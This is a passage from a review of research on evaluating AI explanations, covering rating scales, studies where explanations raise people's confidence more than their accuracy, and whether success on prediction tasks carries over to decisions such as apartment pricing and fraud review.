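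Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, checked an Italian translation of a scale for rating explanations with 15 experts, then interviewed five students about the wording. They removed the item saying that most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly, because only about half of the experts considered it necessary. That item also asks people to guess about others rather than report their own experience. The 20 participants were enough to improve the wording, but too few to show what the scale measures. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not compare the scores with any other measure, and they advise caution because the scale's reliability over time is unknown.

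In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed their scale much more thoroughly. It measures how well people feel they can predict a system, the subjective counterpart of forward simulation. The researchers first asked 20 crowd workers what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. They then asked another 20 about predictability itself, wrote 60 items, and cut these to 12 with the help of six experts and interviews with 25 crowd workers. In the interviews, some people said they felt neutral but chose 5 on the seven-point scale, so the researchers labelled every point in words.

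They then had 200 people rate a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The system had five versions, which differed in how consistent they were and how many examples people saw. In this study, they reduced the scale to six items, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", with an alpha of .96. Ratings differed clearly between six of the ten pairs of versions. The researchers had designed the items to cover three aspects of predictability, but scores on the three correlated at about .9, so they recommend using a single average in most cases.

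Another 200 people rated a real program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. Perceived predictability correlated at .56 with trust and .86 with an older scale called SIPA, which measures how transparent, understandable and predictable people find a system. The new scale and SIPA may measure the same thing, because .86 is about the highest correlation one would expect given the random error in people's answers (the scales' alphas were .87 and .85). One of the new items, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is also about understanding as much as prediction. Schuff and colleagues interpret the .86 correlation as a sign that the two scales overlap but are distinct, which seems doubtful.

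Before giving their ratings, participants had predicted the program's output for new sentences. Their perceived predictability had almost no correlation with their accuracy (r = .05, with a 95% interval of roughly −.09 to .19). Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that the scale predicts accuracy, based on a statistical model that adjusts for trust, SIPA scores and several other measures, and allows for curved relationships. In that model, people with higher perceived predictability predicted somewhat better (p = .01), but this result only describes people who are alike on all the other measures. A bank that knew only how predictable its officers found an AI model would learn almost nothing about which of them could predict it. The statistical model also links accuracy to perceived predictability but not to SIPA, which is hard to trust when the two measures are so similar.

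### What a study with only ratings can conclude

A well-run study can show that an explanation changes people's ratings without showing what they have learned. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether written explanations by a language model make visual explanations easier to understand. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write a text for each of seven visual explanations from published work, including a SHAP chart of a patient's risk of death and a heatmap of a circuit board. All 128 participants saw the visuals both with and without the text, in varying order. Each time, they rated one statement about understanding how the model being explained works and one about trusting its prediction.

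When a text accompanied the visual, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 and perceived trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven visuals, and the results were similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check. People who rarely used explainable AI tools gained the most. This is good evidence that the texts made people feel they understood the models better, although participants who saw the same visual with and without a text could easily guess which version the researchers expected to do better.

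It's less clear why the ratings rose. The text for the circuit board explained that yellow areas had influenced the model most and told inspectors where to look for a fault, which could help someone understand the heatmap. But it also mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study, which is a reason to trust the heatmap even without understanding it. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include accuracy improvements where available.

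People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. This is surprisingly little, since the circuit-board text is more than 150 words long. People may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time puzzling over the picture.

Nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding, which fits the idea that people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model. But the same people gave both ratings after looking at the same page, so anyone who liked the text could have given higher ratings on both. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a cause and that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend adding comprehension checks and error-detection tasks, especially when the stakes are high. Even one question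 per visual, such as which of three new circuit boards the model would reject, would have begun to test whether people had learned anything about the model.

### The case for ratings

A rating item takes seconds to answer, suits almost any explanation, and doesn't require the researcher to know how the model would respond to new inputs. Truss and colleagues collected 1,782 pairs of ratings from 128 people, whereas Hase and Bansal had to train their students in person before testing them. Early in a design process, a bank can use ratings to find out quickly whether most of its officers find a chart confusing, before it pays for a more expensive test.

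Ratings can also explain problems that accuracy scores can't. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt that they had learned less. A university that measured only exam results wouldn't know why students were avoiding the active classes. A chart that makes loan officers think hard might teach them more about the model, but they may stop opening it if they feel it isn't helping.

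This assumes that ratings are some guide to whether people will use a system. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, describe people's experience of a technology's transparency as crucial in shaping trust, satisfaction and use. To test this plausible claim for the loan chart, a researcher would have to compare officers' ratings with how often they opened the chart over the following months. Satisfaction might also affect what people do next. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, start from the idea that the good feeling of a satisfying explanation could motivate people to inquire further. But an officer who already feels she understands the model might instead stop asking questions.

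Satisfaction also matters in itself to people affected by a decision. A rejected applicant wants a reason she can follow and, if possible, something she can do about it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people who were satisfied with a counterfactual explanation also tended to rate it highly for feasibility, consistency and completeness. Feasibility matters to an applicant who wants to succeed next time, and forward simulation would not measure it.

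A person who rates an AI's explanation has an interest in hearing the real reason for the AI's output, but her rating can't show whether she heard it, since people may prefer a plausible false explanation to a true one. To check whether an explanation is correct, somebody has to compare it with the model.

Ratings also can't show that someone is able to predict the model or that people learn more from one explanation than from another. In Hase and Bansal's study, ratings did not predict accuracy. A rise in trust helps only if people trusted the model too little before. If the circuit-board model missed many defects, inspectors who trusted it more after reading the text might let more faulty boards through.

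Comparing ratings between groups is risky even when they measure the right thing. A developer who knows how complicated the loan model is might rate her understanding at 3, while an applicant who has read one sentence about debt gives himself a 4. They are using different standards for understanding the model. Comparing each person's ratings of two explanations, as Truss and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem unless an explanation changes the person's standard. An applicant who learns that the model uses forty figures may lower his rating from 4 to 3 because he now knows more about the model.

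## When explanations raise confidence but not accuracy

Researchers often say that explanations make people more confident about an AI model but not more accurate. This claim can mean several things, and a result that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

### Three gaps

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a new chart explaining the model's decisions.

The officers might rate the chart highly but get no better at predicting the model's decisions. There would be evidence against this gap between ratings and accuracy if the charts with the best ratings also improved predictions the most, or if the officers who rated a chart highest also predicted best.

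The chart might instead make officers more confident in their lending decisions without making those decisions more accurate. If accuracy rose along with confidence, or if officers were right more often when they felt sure, that would be evidence against a gap between confidence and accuracy. A rise in confidence alone isn't always bad, since an officer who gets nine decisions in ten right but doubts most of them should be more confident.

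Officers might also say they understand the model and then fail a test of how it works, which would be a gap between perceived and demonstrated understanding. Such a gap would be less likely if the officers who claimed to understand the model best also scored best, and if they had no reason to lower their ratings after seeing their results.

Researchers also need a baseline without the chart before they can attribute any of these gaps to it, since the officers may already have been overconfident.

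### Ratings and accuracy

In Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings of explanations did not predict their accuracy, and in Baer and colleagues' study the two were at best weakly related. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a different test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent was pursuing, a question that people would get right 25% of the time by guessing.

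People identified 53.0% of the goals when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, but only 28.7%, barely better than guessing, when it was a sentence describing the agent's next action. Yet they gave the two explanations almost the same rating for helping them understand the goal (3.56 and 3.50 out of 5). A forecast of the agent's future rewards came second for accuracy (34.9%) but was rated last for understanding (3.01). A designer relying on the ratings would have picked the best explanation, but wouldn't have known how little the one rated second helped people identify the goal.

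Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With the video, they were right 38% of the time when they felt unconfident, 49% when they felt neutral and 57% when they felt confident, so confidence was some guide to accuracy. With the sentence, accuracy fell as confidence rose, from 33% to 29% to 28%. Towers and colleagues describe this as an opposite correlation, but only 51 of the 400 answers were unconfident, so it's safer to conclude that confidence was no guide to accuracy. People still felt confident about 220 of the 400. One possible reason is that a single move could fit several goals, so nothing in the sentence would alert people to a wrong guess.

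Asking people to choose a favourite explanation can give a different result from asking them to rate each one. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and looked for errors that the researchers had planted in some of it. The favourite format, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, got 13 votes, and plain step-by-step reasoning got 11. But people located 95.5% of the planted errors in the step-by-step reasoning and only 57.1% in the plan format. They also reported errors in correct reasoning less often when it was in the step-by-step format (7.7% compared with 19.2%).

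Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check the model's reasoning. But a difference of two votes is weak evidence of a preference, and the same people gave plain reasoning, the format that worked best, the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and for how far they would rely on it. The difference in false alarms is also weak evidence, because each person checked only one piece of reasoning per format for errors. The percentages are consistent with 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26. The difference in locating errors is much harder to explain by chance.

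### Confidence and decisions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. For each puzzle, they chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. After that, they saw an explanation, either a heatmap or a text by a language model, and could change their answer again.

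The students became more confident after the explanation, but not more accurate. The AI's answer had raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and after the explanation it was 48.8%. Their confidence was 3.66 at the start, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, and some of that rise could have come from spending longer on the problem, because the explanation always came on the third look at the puzzle and no group took a third look without one. Hong and Roth's study has the same weakness, although confidence rose much more there and accuracy barely changed. Cohen and colleagues avoided this weakness for accuracy by running a second experiment with separate groups. People solved 24.6% of harder puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer, and adding explanations made no clear difference.

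They got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. The 20 people who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while the 20 who also saw explanations by a language model scored 72.5%, which was better than the AI alone. These explanations helped people most, and people also rated them higher for understanding, clarity and trust than explanations written by experts.

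Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written question, whereas readers have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. That's plausible, but they also used different AI models for the two tasks, so the LSAT explanations may have been better. Even with those explanations, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers (47.5%, compared with 27.5% without them).

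A reader who can follow an LSAT argument has some chance of finding the flaw in it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested what happens when people can't check the answer. The study showed high school graduates, 25 for each condition, an AI's answers to very hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. All figures in the table are percentages.

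| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 | – |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 56.5 |

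People rated one-sided explanations highest, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when shown them. When the explanation included arguments for both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones than with no explanation.

However, the evidence that one-sided explanations did harm is thin. Each acceptance rate comes from about a hundred judgments. If these are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for how much one-sided explanations raised acceptance, compared with no explanation, is −10 to +18 percentage points for wrong answers and +1 to +26 for correct answers. The study therefore gives better evidence that one-sided explanations helped people accept correct answers than that they misled people about wrong ones. Two-sided explanations did 11 points better than one-sided ones on wrong answers, which is promising but could be due to chance.

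Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, it was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%), compared with 43.9% for one-sided explanations and 40.9% for two-sided ones. They nevertheless write that one-sided explanations and full reasoning significantly increased false trust.

People also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. A different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards to argue that the answer was correct, yet people found them helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the AI's actual reasoning. They seem to have been rating how well the explanation argued for the answer. They also gave the rating after judging the answer, so those who had accepted it may have rated the explanation more generously. People who found the full reasoning helpful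 accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who didn't.

Explanations don't always raise confidence, even when people like them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, most of them managers who plan shifts, decided whether to accept six AI suggestions, such as giving a nurse the day off. They did this once with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without. They generally liked the reasons, but on average they accepted 4.50 suggestions with them and 4.44 without. Their average confidence was 5.75 out of 7 with reasons and 5.69 without.

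With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and experienced planners may have felt confident without the AI's reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues also didn't score whether accepting a suggestion was the right decision, so the result concerns confidence, not accuracy. Eye tracking did show a difference, with the share of viewing time spent on the shift plan itself falling from 73% to 65% when the suggestions came with reasons. Some of that drop is time spent reading the reasons, but people might also have checked the plan less carefully while reporting the same confidence.

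In another part of the study, the same staff used forecasts of how many nurses each shift would need. When the forecasts included a shaded band for uncertainty, which many people misread, average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, but the staff answered the same questions about the forecasts roughly as well as before. Extra information about a model can also lower confidence without lowering accuracy.

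### Testing what people think they understand

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain them. They called the initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had seen SHAP explanations of an AI model.

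The participants played private lenders on a loan website. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests at a time, with cells colored red where a fact raised the predicted risk and blue where it lowered it. Forty people took part over a video call with a researcher, and 107 crowd workers took part online by themselves.

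Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of particular values and how features interacted. The table gives the average ratings.

| Stage | Video call | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
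| After describing in writing how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, but after seeing their results, they rated it lower than they had before any explanation. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and the video group answered 2.85. Guessing would give an average of 1.86 correct answers.

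Writing a description lowered ratings in the video group, as expected from the original illusion. It made little difference online, where people spent less time on it (6.7 minutes compared with 10.9). Chromik and colleagues think the online participants relied on quick impressions and didn't notice what they had missed until they saw their scores. But learning that they got most of a test wrong would lower almost anyone's rating, even if they understood the model fairly well.

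The test was also quite demanding. Six of the questions asked people to place a borrower's predicted risk in the correct 20-percentage-point band, and their predictions were off by only a little more than one band on average. An officer who knows which features matter most could easily make an error that size, so her low score wouldn't show that she was wrong to rate her understanding at 4.

Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved people's understanding. Participants did better than guessing, and the explanations may have helped. The results support the narrower claim that people who had explored SHAP explanations overestimated how well they would do on a test.

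### Possible causes of misplaced confidence

One proposed cause is fluency. An explanation that is easy to read may make people feel that they understand when they don't. Palod and colleagues suggest that this happened with their one-sided explanations, because companies train language models to write answers that people find satisfying. Testing this would require changing how smoothly an explanation reads without changing its content, which they didn't do. Their results also don't fit the idea especially well. People found the AI's long, unpolished reasoning the least helpful, but accepted 64.5% of answers with it, almost as many as with the polished one-sided explanations (66.0%).

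A more drastic test is to give people explanations with no content. Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request that comes with a reason, even if the reason contains no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and Krémer, 2019) compared real explanations, empty ones and none at all in an app that recommended food, and found that empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. But the study had only 30 people in three groups, too few to detect moderate differences in trust. It also measured trust, not perceived understanding.

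In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that bogus explanations did not make people more likely to follow an AI. The AI predicted whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and some participants saw explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect the AI's reasons. People tended to go with their own intuitions, and fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI. Participants may have been harder to persuade because most people already have opinions about pop songs.

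Another possible cause is plausible detail. If an explanation mentions things that a sensible person would consider, people may assume that the model is right and that they know why. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to humans or didn't. Participants who saw explanations that didn't make sense underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. This is good evidence that people judge a model by how reasonable its explanations look. It's less direct evidence for overconfidence, because the study reports people underrating a model with strange explanations rather than overrating one with sensible explanations.

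Plausible detail could still explain some of the other results. A few of Hong and Roth's participants gave up correct predictions because of a persuasive but irrelevant point in GPT-4's explanation. Plausible detail might also be why two-sided explanations seemed to help in Palod and colleagues' study, since these explanations gave people believable reasons to reject an answer as well as to accept it.

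The evidence is strongest for overgeneralising, or drawing conclusions that go beyond what the explanation shows. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, using 200 people and models that predicted disease risk. Participants saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each feature was, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself, shown as a decision tree or an equation.

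Each explanation came with two statements. People could judge one from the explanation, but the correct response to the other was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not in which direction, so people couldn't infer from it whether raising both would raise a person's predicted risk.

When the explanation contained the answer, people were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, the correct response was "cannot infer", and people did far worse. Their best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, while guessing among the three responses would give 33%. "Cannot infer" was correct for half of all the statements, but people chose it for fewer than a quarter.

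People who misread the bar chart or the model itself were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell the answer from it, but there was no clear difference for the map or the counterfactual. For all four kinds of explanation, when the answer was there, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. Confidence was therefore a reasonable guide to accuracy only when people stuck to what the explanation showed.

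Understanding an explanation doesn't seem to protect people from reading too much into it. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people misread the bar chart and the map more often than the counterfactual, which they found harder to understand. But they also found the model itself hard, and they misread it about as often as the two easy explanations. Participants who did well on the statements they could judge were no better or worse than others on the ones they couldn't. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most open to misreading.

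Some of the misreading may have had little to do with the explanations. Many people have heard that a high body mass index is linked to diabetes, and may have answered from that knowledge instead of the chart. People taking a quiz may also assume that every statement must be either true or false.

Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud, which shows more directly how people overgeneralise. One soon decided that credit history affected the predicted risk regardless of a borrower's other details, and found an exception only after loading more loan requests. Others remembered rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part. The colours were accurate for each borrower on the screen, but participants mistakenly expected the same pattern for the next one. Similarly, a loan officer who sees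 a single chart where the loan amount has the longest bar could conclude that the amount usually decides the outcome, and she would have no reason to doubt this until she saw a case where it didn't.

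## Whether success at prediction carries over to real decisions

A bank doesn't employ loan officers to predict its model. It wants them to lend to people who will repay, and it shows them charts in the hope of better lending. Forward and counterfactual simulation are proxy tasks, so a high score on them matters to the bank only if it carries over to loan decisions. The argument that it does needs three premises:

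1. Explanations help people predict the model's outputs.
2. People who predict the model better are better at telling when it is wrong.
3. People who can tell when the model is wrong make better decisions with its help.

Even if all three are true, fewer people may benefit at each step. Suppose 20 of 100 loan officers learn from a chart to predict the model well. If half of them get better at spotting its mistakes, and half of that group act on what they spot, only five officers make better lending decisions.

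Whether explanations help people predict a model depends on the explanation and the task. Heatmaps helped people a good deal with Colin and colleagues' husky classifier but not at all in their task with foxes. Even if the chart does help the officers predict the model, it's unclear how that would affect their lending decisions.

### Predicting a model and spotting its mistakes

To spot a model's mistake, a person needs some idea of both the model's output and the right answer. Suppose a loan officer predicts every decision correctly in a forward simulation test because she has learned that the model refuses anyone with more than three debts. She still doesn't know which of the people it refuses would have repaid. If she assumes that the model is right, she will catch none of its mistakes.

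Chacha Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, make this point more generally. They separate three things a person might understand. The task decision boundary divides applicants who will repay from those who won't. The model decision boundary divides applicants the model approves from those it refuses. Model error is where the two disagree. They argue that people may learn the model's boundary from explanations, but can't learn the task's boundary or the model's errors unless we assume something about their own intuitions. An officer with years of experience might see from the chart that the model gives almost no weight to a steady job and suspect that it refuses too many people who have one, while a newcomer could read the same chart and have no reason to object.

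This makes prediction tests harder to design. Researchers often choose a task where prior knowledge doesn't help, as Baer and colleagues did with abstract curves. The test then measures more cleanly what people have learned about the model, but they also lack the knowledge they would need to notice its mistakes.

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, found that understanding a model better and performing better with it don't always go together. They asked 112 people to judge whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, with help from a model that was right in 75% of the study's cases. Explanations improved people's understanding of the model, both by their own rating and on an objective measure, but information about the model's uncertainty was enough to improve their performance. This makes sense if the aim is to spot mistakes, because a loan officer who reads that the model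 is only 55% sure about a refusal has a reason to check the file again, even if she doesn't know how the model weighs debts.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) found that explanations added nothing to the effect of a tutorial that had helped people calibrate their reliance on an AI. The paper suggests a similar reason, that the explanations may have helped people understand the AI but not recognise when it was uncertain. This is a guess, because the study didn't ask people how well they understood the explanations.

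### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran the largest test of whether people who can predict a model also use it well. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the selling prices of New York apartments, in most cases with a model's help. Some had a model with two features and others had one with eight. Some saw a "clear" model, with its workings on the screen, and others saw a "black box", which gave only the prediction. The clear two-feature model was simple enough to work out by hand:

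price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each one, and the models' rounded predictions were almost always identical. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, 252 of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < .001). Converting the test statistic suggests a large advantage of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is unsurprising because they could see the formula.

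This advantage did not carry over to their own estimates. On ten ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = .50), even though they said they were slightly more confident in its predictions. The four groups with a model were about equally accurate. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

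The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a serious mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. One real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. People with a model's help estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people without it. The other apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model valued it at about $1.5 million.

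People who could see the model's workings were generally less likely to correct its estimate for the three-bathroom apartment. The table gives rough effect sizes, converted from the reported test statistics. A negative figure means people with a clear model corrected it less than people with a black box.

| Experiment | People compared | What was different | Effect of a clear model (standard deviations) | p |
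|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998 | New York prices | −0.19 | .003 |
| 2 | 598 | Prices divided by ten | −0.34 | < .001 |
| 3 | 802 | People gave their own price before meeting the model | −0.01 | .85 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People didn't guess the model's prediction | −0.37 | < .001 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | 0.00 | .996 |

The effects are modest, but they are in the opposite direction from what one would hope. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with a formula don't notice that the apartment is strange. In the fourth experiment, the effect disappeared when people were shown a message telling them to consider the layout, which fits this explanation. This isn't conclusive, because the message pointed to exactly what the model had got wrong and would probably have helped people no matter what had distracted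 them.

In the first two experiments, guessing the model's prediction wrongly may even have helped people choose their own price. People with a black box seem to have assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low a prediction. Each person's guess stayed on the screen while they chose a price, so a low guess may have kept their estimate down. People who knew the formula guessed high. This can't be the whole explanation, since clear models also did harm in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's predictions.

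A pilot for the third experiment suggests another reason why learning a model might make its mistakes harder to see. People priced each apartment before seeing the model's prediction for it, but they had already seen its predictions for earlier apartments. The first estimates of people shown the clear two-feature model were closer to its predictions than other people's were. They had apparently started to use its formula. A loan officer who has learned to judge loans by a model's formula will predict the model well, but she can no longer check it independently.

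These experiments are stronger evidence about transparency than about skill at prediction. The people with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at predicting it, yet the first three rows of the table group them with the people who predicted best. A direct test would compare people who had the same model, to see whether those who predicted it best also corrected its mistakes more often. The experiments also used a single model and one kind of mistake, and the participants were not experts at the task.

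### Twenty-four plates of food

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a prediction task with a decision task, both about the fat content of meals. People saw 24 plates of food along with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either similar plates of food or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

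In the prediction task, people said what the AI would decide. The researchers analysed the answers of 183 people, who trusted the examples more than the ingredient lists and preferred them. In the decision task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. They trusted the ingredient lists more and preferred them, but they were better at catching the AI's mistakes when they had the examples.

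This study casts more doubt on people's ratings than on prediction tasks, though researchers often cite it as evidence that prediction tasks are misleading. It does show that people's opinion of an explanation can depend on what they are using it for. But a designer who chose between the two explanations by their ratings in the prediction task would have picked the examples, which turned out to be better for catching mistakes. If she had used the ratings from the decision task, which is supposed to be the more realistic test, she would have picked the ingredient lists. People's trust and preferences reversed between the tasks, but that doesn't establish that someone who predicts an AI well will decide badly with it.

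### Three fraud analysts

A loan officer can also spot a model's mistake and still not make a better decision. She may know that the model set the wrong limit on a loan but not know the right one. Or she may catch ten small mistakes and miss one that costs more than the other ten combined.

A study of credit card fraud shows how much the cost of mistakes can matter. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations made professional fraud analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with the same three analysts, the same company and new transactions, but made it more like the analysts' real job. They reduced the share of fraudulent transactions from half to 15%, as in the company's own data, and let analysts pass a suspicious case to a senior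 colleague as well as approve or decline it. Analysts also reviewed 500 transactions in each condition, up from 200 or 300.

The researchers changed the measure of success too. Accuracy treats a $10 order and a $1,000 order alike, and treats blocking an honest customer as no better or worse than letting a thief through. They replaced it with what they call percent dollar regret:

regret = 1 − revenue the decisions would bring in ÷ revenue from perfect decisions

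Blocking a legitimate $100 order might lose the sale and perhaps the customer's future business. Approving a fraudulent one means refunding the card's owner, losing the goods and perhaps attracting more fraud. The researchers assume that blocking the legitimate order costs $80 on average and approving the fraudulent one costs $300.

Analysts worked with the transaction data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and then with an explanation added as well. The explanation methods SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter each selected six features. Two other conditions were placebos, one with randomly chosen features and the other with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the transaction's timestamp.

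| Shown to the analysts | Regret (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) | Frauds caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 |
| … and SHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 |
| … and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 |
| … and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 |
| … and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 |

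The score raised analysts' accuracy by almost six points but barely changed regret. Analysts blocked fewer honest customers (12%, down from 18.7%) but caught hardly any more frauds, and missing a fraud costs more than blocking an honest customer. Adding explanations didn't clearly improve any measure of their decisions, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 15 seconds per transaction. Yet analysts said "I'm sure" over ten percentage points more often with the real explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant explanations produced no such rise, so having something extra to read doesn't explain it.

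Amarasinghe and colleagues credit their different conclusion to the more realistic design. But the new measure of success can't be the whole reason, because the explanations didn't raise plain accuracy this time either. The lower rate of fraud or the option to escalate might explain the change, or the earlier result might have been partly luck. The researchers changed several things at once, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

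It also can't rule out a modest benefit. Each condition had 500 transactions, 15% of them fraudulent, so there were only about 75 frauds to catch in each. Pooling the three real explanations and treating the cases as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −23 to +3 percentage points for their effect on the share of frauds caught, compared with the score alone. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but some of the apparent harm may come from the order of the conditions. The analysts worked with the score alone before seeing any explanations, saw the placebos last, and tended to approve more transactions as the study went on.

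### Matching papers to reviewers

Another project at Carnegie Mellon University looked at how academic conferences choose reviewers for papers. Software gives each possible reviewer an affinity score, which measures how similar their past work is to the new paper, and a person makes the final choice. Experts who do this job are hard to recruit, so *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a proxy task for crowd workers. Each of 271 people read 16 short summaries and, for each one, chose which of three news articles it summarised. They had three minutes per question and could see an affinity score for each article.

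Twelve of the questions were hard because all three articles were on the same subject. The article with the highest score was the right one in only a third of these, no better than guessing. People who saw just the scores chose correctly 46.6% of the time. Adding SHAP highlights, which marked the words that had raised or lowered the score, cut this to 35.2%. Highlighting each article's key sentences, as chosen by a summarising program, cut it to 36.7%.

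The researchers also designed highlights for this task. For each sentence of the summary, a program found the most similar sentences in each article and marked them in a matching colour. With the better of two versions, people answered 58.6% of the hard questions correctly and took 33 seconds on average instead of 42. Most people in every group said their highlights were helpful, including the groups whose accuracy had fallen.

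SHAP failed here because it explains the affinity score, which was useless on the hard questions. Even a correct explanation of a bad score can direct people to the wrong words. In one example, a detail about rivers rising after a volcano erupted set the right article apart, but SHAP's highlights didn't make that detail stand out.

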